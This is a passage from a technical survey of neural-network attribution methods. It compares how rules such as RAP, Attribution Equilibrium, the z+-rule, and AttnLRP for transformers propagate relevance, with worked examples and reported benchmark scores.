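On VOC 2007 with VGG-16, the map's highest point fell on an object of the requested class in 84.9% of cases, compared with 76.6% for contrastive excitation backprop and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. For outlines on ImageNet, relative sectional propagation scored 60.8 and RAP 59.5. That gain is smaller than the difference between RAP's two results, 62.2 in the 2019 paper and 59.5 here, which came from different software versions of the network.

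Gur and colleagues designed attribution-guided factorization to find the pixels that the network identifies as belonging to a class, rather than the pixels that most affect the classification. They argue that prominent objects produce strong activations, which shift relevance towards those objects whichever class the user asks about. They call this the *saliency bias*.

To counter it, they begin with a modified set of class scores. Each score is the target's logit multiplied by a factor that is 1 for the target and smaller for classes whose logits are further from the target's. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With logits of 4, 3 and 0, explaining the second class gives the three classes probabilities of 0.39, 0.46 and 0.14, where an ordinary softmax gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The target now comes first, but this works only if its logit is positive. If it is negative, the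 factors make the other scores less negative and the target comes last. The method therefore depends on a zero point that has no fixed meaning for a softmax classifier.

At each layer, the method distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. It uses this influence map to split the activations and their gradients into foreground and background. It then adds the results to a version of the influence map that ignores activations and so follows texture less closely. Finally, it subtracts the excess equally from all neurons with non-zero relevance, as RAP does.

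Gur and colleagues removed pixels from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, least relevant first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a larger area is better. They explained either the predicted class or the correct class.

| | Predicted class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-guided factorization | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| Contrastive LRP | 29.8 | 31.6 |

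RAP's score is the same in both columns, as expected, since it ignores the class. Without its additions to the influence map, the new method scored 38.2 for the predicted class, slightly less than RAP. The additions therefore help little for the top class, and the argument for them depends on the results in the other column.

The paper also tests a contrastive start for networks trained without class labels. The method finds the other image most similar to the one being explained, subtracts its output scores from those of the explained image, and propagates the difference. On one such network, this scored 37.8 in the removal test, compared with 36.9 without the other image. But adding the two sets of scores instead of subtracting them gave 37.4, so less than half of the improvement came from the contrast.

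### Attribution Equilibrium

Nam and Lee first posted their method in 2022 as *Gradient Hedging* and published it in 2025 as *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium*. The published version again starts from an intermediate layer, with each activation multiplied by the average gradient of its channel, but this time the starting map keeps its negative values.

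Write τ for the sum of the absolute values in that map. The method first scales the positive values to sum to τ and the negative values to sum to −τ. It then multiplies the positive values by γ, a number between 1 and 2 that the user chooses. The surplus of positive over negative relevance is therefore (γ − 1)τ. The layer below receives relevance in four parts:

- the positive and negative relevance, divided in proportion to activation times absolute weight, with a total of (γ − 1)τ
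- the positive relevance before multiplication by γ, divided among active neurons by absolute weight alone, with a total of τ
- the negative relevance, divided among *inactive* neurons by absolute weight, with a total of −τ
- a uniform shift, which subtracts τ in equal parts from the active neurons

The new total is (γ − 2)τ. At γ = 1, the relevance of the active neurons sums to zero and that of the inactive ones to −τ. The method repeats the balancing and division at every layer down to the pixels.

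For a small example, let A and B be neurons in the starting layer, with values of 1 and −2, so τ = 3. Give the layer below a fourth neuron that is inactive but connected to B. Balancing changes the starting values to 3 and −3. With γ = 1, the four lower neurons receive:

| | First | Second | Third | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By influence, from A | 1.50 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 0 |
| By influence, from B | −1.09 | −0.27 | −1.64 | 0 |
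| To active neurons, by weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To inactive neurons, by weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Uniform shift | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.41 | 0.10 | −0.51 | −3 |

The starting map had twice as much evidence against the class as for it, and balancing made the two equal. Nam and Lee had objected that ordinary LRP makes the size of the explained output nearly irrelevant. Their method replaces the ratio between support and opposition with the user's choice of γ, so a map can still show *where* the support and opposition lie, but not their original ratio.

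The method also loses the direction of influence below the starting layer, because it uses absolute weights in every part of the division. The signs come from the starting map, the inactive neurons and the shift. The method is class-discriminative because gradients differ between classes, but the lower layers mainly trace the starting map back to finer detail.

The value of −3 on the inactive neuron looks extreme because the example has only one such neuron. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) found that on average 48% of VGG-16's neurons were inactive on ImageNet images, so in practice many neurons share this relevance. A neuron can be relevant to the output even when it passes nothing on, contrary to the reasoning behind giving inactive neurons this relevance. In the network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), an input of 2 gives an output of 1 because the ReLU is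 off. *Switched linear projections* makes the general point that something in the input must have turned such neurons off.

An experiment in *Respect the model* (2024) indicates that the pattern of active and inactive neurons carries much of the information that the classifier uses. The experimenters recorded which neurons were on and off for an image, replaced the image with a constant input such as all zeros, and ran the network again with the recorded pattern held fixed. In one version, the network was almost as accurate as it was with the real images.

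### Pointing, outlines and the ablation

The pointing scores below cover all labelled classes in VOC 2007, including those the network failed to predict. "Difficult" images are the harder subset from Zhang and colleagues' test.

| | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution Equilibrium | 0.878 | 0.758 | 0.897 | 0.797 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.866 | 0.740 | 0.903 | 0.823 |
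| Relative sectional propagation | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.859 | 0.749 |
| Attribution-guided factorization | 0.824 | 0.672 | 0.645 | 0.507 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 0.766 | 0.634 | 0.857 | 0.741 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.719 | 0.521 | 0.852 | 0.779 |

Attribution Equilibrium clearly outperformed the two older contrastive methods, but it starts from something close to a Grad-CAM map, while they start from the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, warn that applying methods at different layers skews comparisons between them. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the gap between methods narrows considerably when they are compared at the same layers. Grad-CAM is the fairest comparison here, and Attribution Equilibrium did better than it by 1.2 percentage points on VGG-16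 and worse by 0.6 on ResNet-50.

The marked area did change. On VGG-16, only 12.5% of pixels had positive relevance, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM. A heatmap that marks only a dog's face is easier to read than one that covers most of the photograph. But the size of the marked area depends partly on γ and the shift, which determine how much relevance can stay positive. Nam and Lee report that lowering γ concentrates the map and improves the pointing score.

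They also ran an *ablation*, leaving out parts of the rule while keeping γ fixed at 2. The scores are percentages, first for all images and then for the difficult ones.

| Parts used | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Division by influence | 83.9 / 69.6 | 85.6 / 72.6 |
| Division by influence, uniform shift | 87.2 / 73.2 | 88.5 / 76.9 |
| Division by weight among active and inactive neurons | 84.3 / 71.8 | 81.2 / 68.4 |
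| Everything except the uniform shift | 83.3 / 71.1 | 86.4 / 74.1 |
| Everything | 87.2 / 74.8 | 88.5 / 77.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the uniform shift, which RAP already had. With the shift in place, treating active and inactive neurons by weight added nothing on the full set of images. On the difficult images, it added 1.6 points for VGG-16 and 0.2 for ResNet-50.

Subtracting a constant leaves the order of the active neurons in that layer unchanged, so its benefit for finding the highest point must come from the layers below. There, negative relevance from weak neurons cancels part of the positive relevance, especially at positions that feed mainly weak neurons. The method still relies on cancellation, but the cancellation now removes background instead of breaking up the object.

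Attribution-guided factorization matched object outlines better than Attribution Equilibrium did. Its average precision on the 4,276 ImageNet photographs was 0.598 for VGG-16 and 0.622 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.549 and 0.559. Relative sectional propagation also outperformed Attribution Equilibrium on ResNet-50, at 0.608. Attribution Equilibrium had the lowest ratio of relevance outside the outline to relevance inside it, 0.456 on VGG-16 against 0.678 for attribution-guided factorization. These results are consistent, because a map confined to a face or a wheel usually puts little relevance outside the object but misses most of the object itself.

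Nam and Lee distrust removal tests, so they inserted pixels instead. They started from a blank, blurred image, added the most relevant 1% to 20% of each photograph, and measured accuracy, which rose faster with their method than with the others. This is better evidence than an outline because it involves the network's response. However, the test favours compact maps, since a patch that shows an intact face is easy to recognize, while the same number of scattered pixels may not be, even if the network relied on them in the original photograph.

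### Why a sharp outline is weak evidence

An outline score measures how well a map matches what a person drew, so it doesn't test whether the map explains the network's decision. The 2019 paper inadvertently shows this by also listing methods trained specifically to outline objects. These methods don't explain any classifier, yet the best of them scored 64.2 on ImageNet, above RAP's 62.2.

If a network recognizes horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, a correct map should highlight the tag, but a test that checks whether relevance falls within the horse's outline would penalize that map. Nam and colleagues mention such tags as a reason to examine a network's decisions. In the same paper, however, they call relevance on backgrounds and watermarks unreasonable and count it against earlier methods. A rule that makes such relevance negative produces tidier maps whether or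 not the network used the watermark.

Scores that take signs into account have a similar problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses dual-polarity precision, which rewards positive relevance inside the outline and negative relevance outside it, treating negative values as evidence against the class. RAP gives the background negative relevance because the background had little influence. RAP could therefore score well without identifying any evidence against the class.

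### The case for measuring influence

Influence can still be worth measuring. Someone checking which parts of an image a network relied on may not care about direction, and a signed map can hide a region whose large positive and negative effects cancel. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the sign of the gradient in integrated gradients depends on how strongly the method perturbs the input. A negative gradient therefore need not mean a negative contribution, and adding maps made at different perturbation strengths can cancel real effects. The paper recommends squared gradients unless the method is designed to use the sign.

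Users treat negative values inconsistently. According to *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), a negative score can be ranked below zero, treated as zero, or replaced by its absolute value. The paper uses absolute values for integrated gradients because negative scores can also show what distinguishes the classes.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) compares the two quantities within one method. At each step along the path from the reference to the input, the method divides the change in output among the inputs using non-negative weights. A variant multiplies each weight by the sign of that input's gradient. Suppose the output rises throughout, and an input receives 0.3 on one step with a positive gradient and 0.3 on another with a negative one. Over the two steps, the standard version gives it a total of 0.6, while the variant gives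 it 0. The paper concludes that the two versions' maps capture different properties, because the variant keeps only influence with a consistent direction.

Influence is also a limited measure of relevance, because an input can affect the output without containing information about the signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows this with two inputs. Input x₁ is a signal s plus a disturbance d, and x₂ is the disturbance alone. The model recovers the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. If s = 1 and d = 3, the contributions are 4 and −3, and RAP's first step turns them into 0.57 and 0.43. The model depends on x₂, because without it the output would be 4 instead of 1. But a reader who sees 43% of the relevance on x₂ may wrongly conclude that it contains information about the signal. The signed map, (4, −3), at least shows that the model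 subtracts x₂.

A method that stores support and opposition separately, as the game in *Playing the Network Backward* does, lets a user see both direction and influence. In the three-neuron example, a user can't recover the most active neuron's net effect of −6 or its total influence of 10 from RAP's value of 1.10.

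## Whether the map still depends on the starting signal

Under the z⁺-rule, Gu and colleagues got nearly the same map for "zebra" and "elephant", and they blamed the network's ReLU masks and pooling switches. Sixt and colleagues rejected that explanation in 2020 and traced the similarity to the matrix M in R = Mq, where q is the starting signal. M is a product of one matrix per layer, and under the z⁺-rule none of these matrices has a negative entry. As more of them are multiplied together, the columns of the product normally become parallel, so every starting signal gives the same map up to scale.

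### How the start gets lost

Suppose a layer has two neurons above and two below, and that its matrix of fractions has the rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The first upper neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. The second upper neuron passes on 40% and 60%. If every layer has this matrix, three different starts develop as follows:

| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity of these two | From (1, −1) |
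|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.838 | (0.3, −0.3) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.984 | (0.09, −0.09) |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.99999 | (0.00243, −0.00243) |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each layer multiplies the difference between the first two signals by 0.3, so after five layers 0.3⁵ = 0.00243 of it remains. Both signals approach (4/7, 3/7), the only division of relevance that this matrix leaves unchanged.

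A matrix has *rank 1* if all its columns are multiples of a single column c. Multiplying such a matrix by any start gives c times a number, so the start can change only the map's scale or sign. If every layer conserves relevance, that number is the sum of the starting values. For example, the values in the start (5, −4) have opposite signs but sum to 1, and after five layers the start becomes (0.582, 0.418), close to the results from the other two starts.

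Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 if the matrices converge to a limit. Each new column is a mixture of the previous columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of directions keeps narrowing. The proof excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles only when they have no non-zero entries in the same position, which means that two neurons pass their relevance to separate sets of neurons below.

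Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because neurons at distant positions take input from separate parts of the image. With 1×1 filters, convergence happens only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so the mixing gradually spreads across the image.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but convergence can be fast. In a simulation using random non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, Sixt and colleagues found that the columns became identical, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. The simulation treated all filters as 1×1, so it did not include positions in the image.

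Negative entries can prevent this. In the hand-worked network, the generic step divides one unit of relevance on h₁ into (3, −2, 0) and one unit on h₂ into (1/3, 2/3, 0), so the difference between a start on h₁ and a start on h₂ grows by a factor of 8/3. Under the z⁺-rule, the two divisions are (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 2/3, 0), and the same difference shrinks to 2/3 of its original size. The generic step can amplify small differences, which is why it keeps the class information and also why its maps are noisy.

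### What a contrastive start recovers

The start (1, −1) in the table is multiplied by 0.3 at each layer but keeps its direction. Its values sum to zero, so it has no component along the common direction (4/7, 3/7), and only the difference between the two outputs remains. Software that divides the map by its largest value turns (0.00243, −0.00243) back into (1, −1). A contrastive start can therefore restore class information that is not visible in either class's own map.

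The remaining difference may be very small, though. Single-precision numbers hold about seven significant digits, so if each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, it would be lost to rounding error after about 14 layers.

With more than two neurons, contrastive maps can also become alike. For example, with three classes, the matrix with rows (10, 1, 4), (1, 10, 4) and (4, 4, 7), all divided by 15, multiplies (1, −1, 0) by 0.6 and (1, 1, −2) by 0.2. The contrast between the first and third classes, (1, 0, −1), is half the sum of these two vectors. After five layers with this matrix, the coefficient of the first vector is 243 times that of the second, and the rescaled result is about (1, −0.99, −0.01), almost exactly the contrast between the first and *second* classes.

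Sixt and colleagues make a similar objection to contrastive excitation backprop. The method subtracts just below the output, and they expect the maps to become class-insensitive again if more fully connected layers follow. They also say that contrastive LRP does not remove the underlying convergence. Both points are correct, but enough of the difference between classes survived in VGG-16 for contrastive starts to clearly outperform ordinary LRP at finding evidence for the second most probable class.

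### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on 200 validation images, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on small images.

The first test used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. SSIM compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The z⁺-rule and the other converging methods scored very close to 1. The remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

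The second was the parameter randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new map with the original. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z⁺ map, as a rank-1 matrix would allow, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the reversed map and kept the higher score. The methods fell into the same two groups, and one group's maps hardly changed even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights.

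The third test, *cosine similarity convergence*, leaves the network unchanged and randomizes the relevance. It places two random vectors on a layer, passes both down and measures their cosine similarity at every layer below, separately at each position in convolutional layers. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. All the methods tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99 except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, although the αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. That setting also gave noisier maps. The usual α = 2 and β = 1 did converge, even though its matrices contain negative entries and the theorem doesn't cover it. On the six-layer network, the z⁺-rule's median similarity was above 0.999999.

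Sixt and colleagues compared VGG-16's z⁺ maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference, which measures its absolute size, was 0.000371.

DeepLIFT passed because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. It keeps the two separate, but positive relevance in a lower layer can come either from positive relevance through a positive weight or from negative relevance through a negative weight. Sixt and colleagues built an *ablated* version that removes this exchange, so positive relevance follows only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones. This leaves two separate chains. The positive chain multiplies non-negative matrices, and so does the negative chain once its layers are taken in pairs, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative.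 The ablated version converged about as fast as the z⁺-rule. (On ResNet-50, numerical problems spoiled its scores in the lowest layers.)

The ablation is the best evidence that the missing exchange of signs causes the problem, because it changes one part of a method that otherwise passes. It also shows that keeping positive and negative relevance in separate columns isn't enough.

### Different rules in different layers

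One remedy is to use the z⁺-rule only in the layers where it does the least harm. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a *composite* of rules that was already common practice. It uses LRP-0 or a small ε in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ-rule, with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers. The first layer often gets a *flat rule*, which spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. For a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the maps made with a single rule in every layer hardly changed with the class, while the composite maps highlighted the requested animal.

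They then measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the labelled object's bounding box. They used CaffeNet for VOC 2007 and VGG-16 for ImageNet. "Small" objects are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

| | VOC, all | VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 1, no flat rule | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
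| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

The composite did much better than the z⁺-rule on VOC, where a picture can show several labelled classes. On ImageNet, which labels one class per picture, this version of the composite did slightly worse overall and better only on small objects. These results are consistent with the composite mainly helping the map distinguish between objects.

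However, Sixt and colleagues found that the composite still converges, but in lower layers. LRP-0 can change how much relevance reaches each position of the last convolutional layer. Below that layer, the z⁺-rule divides each position's relevance in nearly fixed proportions. When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's weights, the composite maps changed, but mostly in how strong whole regions were.

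Suppose the last convolutional layer has a left and a right position, and each passes its relevance to a separate pair of pixels. The left position always splits its relevance 80 to 20, and the right 30 to 70. If starting from "cat" sends 3 units of relevance to the left and 1 to the right, the map is (2.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7). If starting from "dog" sends 1 and 3, the map is (0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 2.1). The maps distinguish a cat on the left from a dog on the right, but within each region the first pixel always gets the same share of the region's relevance, whichever class is chosen.

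Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe the same limit for a layer with 8 × 8 positions, where the starting signal can adjust the map only on an 8 × 8 grid. This would matter when the evidence for two classes is in the same place, as with two breeds of cat. A bounding-box test can't detect the problem, because the box is the same for both breeds.

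How well the remedy works also depends on the architecture. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so LRP-0 has several layers to act on. ResNet-50 has only one, after a step that averages over all positions. Its last convolutional layers have 7 × 7 positions, so a few overlapping 3 × 3 filters mix information from nearly the whole image. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent convergence across the image in ResNet-50.

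### The right object for the wrong answer

The z⁺-rule has done very well on a test where the relevant object is known. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) generated 10,000 images of simple 3D shapes on a plain background, with 3 to 10 objects in each. A network had to answer questions about the images, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 of the questions, the answer depended on a single object, so a good map should put most of its relevance on that object.

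The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. LRP put 85% of its relevance on the right object on average, compared with 71% for integrated gradients and 43% for gradient × input. The best LRP setting used the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer and the bounded-input rule at the input. A composite with the ε-stabilized rule in the last three layers did equally well or slightly worse, and using that rule in all fully connected layers was consistently worse. Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark itself, so these scores are the best each method could reach. The tuning doesn't explain why the z⁺-rule, which is known for ignoring the class, performed best.

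In the experiment by Sixt and Landgraf described earlier, the z⁺ map changed with the question but not with the answer. About ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the scale when the question changed as when the answer did. Changing the question changes the activations and therefore the matrix M, while changing the answer changes only q.

Sixt and Landgraf also quote a later version of the benchmark paper, in which Arras and colleagues suggest that convergence may dominate only in networks with very many layers. The measurements don't support this, because the six-layer network had already converged almost completely, and the question-answering network has more than six layers.

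Arras and colleagues make a better argument about image classifiers in general. A network trained to name one object per picture detects all the important features in the same way for every class, and only the last layer combines them into separate scores. They are therefore not surprised that maps for different classes look similar, and consider class discrimination a somewhat overstated goal for such networks.

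Shared features explain why the maps cover the same places, but not why they should assign the same amounts of relevance, because the last layer can weight a feature heavily for one class and hardly at all for another. The benchmark shows that the z⁺-rule can find the object whose features the network has selected, but not that its map explains why the network chose its answer.

### What parameter randomization can test

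In a second reply, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*) found that the randomization test contradicts occlusion tests, a form of perturbation test. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, they covered the 30 most relevant patches of each image with pieces of a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better in this test than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the gradient methods did better in the randomization test.

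One reason is that the randomization test rewards noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is tiny. With variances of 0.04 and C₂ = 0.0009, it is 0.011. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for a scaled squared error. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good score has nothing to do with the weights.

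Another reason is that a randomized network has not changed completely. An input that has no effect on the untouched lower layers stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers compute. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, much of the calculation bypasses the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, and the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values. The LRP map also barely changed, because most of its relevance passed through the skip connection. A faithful map should stay similar in such a case.

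Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose one group of activations is at least K times as large as an equally big second group, and the first group's total contribution to a neuron is positive. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution around zero, the probability that the second group contributes at least as much is no more than

½ − arctan(K) / π

For K = 5, this is about 6%. Regions with strong activations will therefore usually dominate the map before and after randomization.

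For these reasons, the test can't rank methods, and Binder and colleagues recommend it only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects a map at all. They agree that changing a network's weights should change its explanation. The random-class comparison also used SSIM, and noise can lower those scores too, so the gradient methods' scores of 0.4 to 0.8 are weaker evidence in their favor.

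It does much less to defend the z⁺-rule. The random-class test and cosine similarity convergence both keep the trained network intact, so the similarity can't come from leftover parts of a randomized network. Noise can't explain it either, because noise makes maps differ. A map can also get a good occlusion score for the predicted class even if it would be the same for any class.

### Is the map turning into the input?

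Sixt and colleagues proved that different starts end up with a common direction, but did not show what that direction looks like. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that it looks like the input image. They measure this *alignment* as the cosine similarity between the map and the input.

Their argument starts from which neurons are active. For example, eight neurons might have weight vectors of length 1, spaced 45° apart, and receive an input of (1, 0). The active neurons have the weights (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so they all point roughly towards the input. If the signals arriving at them from above are 1, 1 and −1, an ordinary gradient adds the first two vectors and subtracts the third, giving (1, 1.41), which is 55° away from the input. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal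 and gives (1.71, 0.71), which is only 22.5° away.

Zheng and colleagues prove that with enough random neurons, spread evenly over all directions, filtering of this kind reproduces the input almost exactly. They also prove a second theorem for deeper networks: if the relevance at a hidden layer already resembles that layer's activations, the relevance one layer down aligns better with the input than if the hidden layer's relevance were random. The second theorem requires weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Random weights in large layers come close to meeting this condition, but the weights of a trained VGG-16 deviate more from it.

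On this account, maps survive randomization because random weights produce alignment at least as well as trained ones. On VGG-16, the filtered maps resembled the input more closely with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's maps kept the edges of the bird but lost the leaves and branches in the background, because the background activated few neurons in the higher layers. A map that shows a recognizable object is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation, since an untrained network can produce a clearer picture.

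The alignment account covers more methods than the rank-1 account. The rank-1 theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation or to RectGrad, which keeps only contributions above a threshold, because neither method multiplies by a fixed non-negative matrix. Zheng and colleagues explain both methods and the z⁺-rule with one mechanism. This wider scope is a gain because Sixt and colleagues had called guided backpropagation a different kind of failure.

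The two accounts also differ on which changes to the upper layers should matter. Zheng and colleagues take the rank-1 account to mean that no change to these layers can affect the map, whereas in their own account a change matters if it destroys alignment. To test this, they set most weights to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in the linear layer and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much more of their content than under randomization.

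This result refutes the strong claim that the upper layers never matter, but it is weaker evidence against the theorem itself. Deleting nearly all the weights can leave neurons with no inputs in common, which is the case the theorem excludes. The deletion also lets relevance enter the convolutional layers at only a few points, and Sixt and colleagues had already said that convergence across an image is slow. Randomized dense layers don't reveal this slow convergence because they spread relevance widely.

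Zheng and colleagues also tested Binder and colleagues' proposal that strong activations shape the map. They started the backward pass at a chosen layer of VGG-16, once from the strongest 10% of its activations and once from the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed when the starting layer was near the input, but both matched the original map when it was higher. From higher layers, then, the map does not depend on the size of the activations at the starting layer. Strong activations further down may still shape it, because relevance from either start passes through them. The rank-1 account predicts the same outcome for the z⁺-rule, since the maps from any two positive starting signals should converge if enough layers lie below them.

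For the z⁺-rule, the two accounts are compatible. Repeated mixing explains why different starting signals produce the same map, and alignment explains why that map resembles the photograph. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which input information the network uses rather than a score for each pixel. Even read that way, a z⁺ map started from a single logit can't show which of that information favours one class over another.

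## Starting signals and rules for transformers

The networks in the preceding sections multiply activations by fixed weights. Transformers, which are used in today's language models and many image classifiers, also multiply activations by one another and divide them by values computed from the input. The generic step has no rule for either operation.

### What attention and normalization do to relevance

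A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or image patches, and represents each one by a vector of activations. *Attention* moves information between tokens. The network computes a *key* k_i and a *value* v_i for each token that can be read, and a *query* q for the token doing the reading. Query and keys together give each token a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

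s_i = q · k_i,  p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_i' exp(s_i'),  o = Σ_i p_i v_i

(Real networks also scale the scores by a constant and run many such *heads* side by side.)

In a simple example, an attention head works with single numbers and reads from two tokens. The query is 1, the keys are 1.39 and 0, and the values are 10 and 5. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is 8 + 1 = 9.

Each term p_i v_i is a product of two computed quantities. For y = ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, so gradient × input assigns the full ab to a and another ab to b. The softmax complicates attribution further because it depends only on the differences between scores and produces weights even when every score is zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the resulting error for gradient × input in a simplified attention head. The method assigns the inputs too much relevance,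 by twice the p-weighted covariance between scores and values. In the example, that covariance is 1.11, so the query and the keys each get 1.11 on top of the 9 that goes to the values, for a total of 11.2.

*LayerNorm*, the third troublemaker, rescales each token's vector. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

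Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. The sum of gradient × input measures how fast the output changes when all inputs are scaled together, so it is almost zero. For the vector (3, 2, 1), the first output is 1.22, but gradient × input gives (0.61, −0.82, 0.20), which sums to zero apart from rounding. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of total relevance that survives is ε / (variance + ε), or about 0.0015% here if ε is 10⁻⁵. Many language models normalize right before they compute the logits, so nearly all of the total is lost in the first step of the backward pass.

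### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating two things as constants during the backward pass: the attention weights p_i and the standard deviation in LayerNorm. Both operations are then linear, and the generic step applies. For attention, it gives

R(v_i) = ( p_i v_i / Σ_i' p_i' v_i' ) · R(o)

If several tokens read from token i, it receives the sum of these shares. For LayerNorm on a vector with N entries, the rule is

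R(x_i) = Σ_j ( x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_i' x_i' (δ_i'j − 1/N) ) · R(y_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The vector (3, 2, 1) now gets (2.45, −0.82, −0.41), which sums to 1.22. The two tokens in the attention example get 8 and 1, and the query and keys get nothing.

One half of the remedy contributes much more than the other. Ali and colleagues started from blank text, inserted words in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better.

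| | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Normalization held fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both held fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement comes from LayerNorm. Fixing only the attention weights helped a little on two of these datasets and hurt on the third.

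### AttnLRP

Conservative propagation can't explain why the head read mostly from the first token. If the query in the example were 0 instead of 1, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would fall from 9 to 7.5. The reading token's query therefore affects the output but receives no relevance.

*AttnLRP* sends relevance there in three steps. It first splits each product equally between weight and value:

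R(p_i) = R(v_i) = ½ · ( p_i v_i / o ) · R(o)

It then passes the weights' relevance through the softmax, using gradient × input for this one operation:

R(s_i) = s_i · ( R(p_i) − p_i Σ_i' R(p_i') )

Finally, it splits each score's relevance equally between query and key. (With vectors, it divides the relevance entry by entry in the same way.)

In the example, values and weights each receive (4, 0.5). The softmax step gives the first score 1.39 × (4 − 0.8 × 4.5) = 0.55 and the second score nothing, because its value is zero. The query and the first key get 0.28 each. Adding each token's key and value gives:

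| | First token | Second token | Reading token, through its query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 9.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| Conservative propagation | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| AttnLRP | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 |

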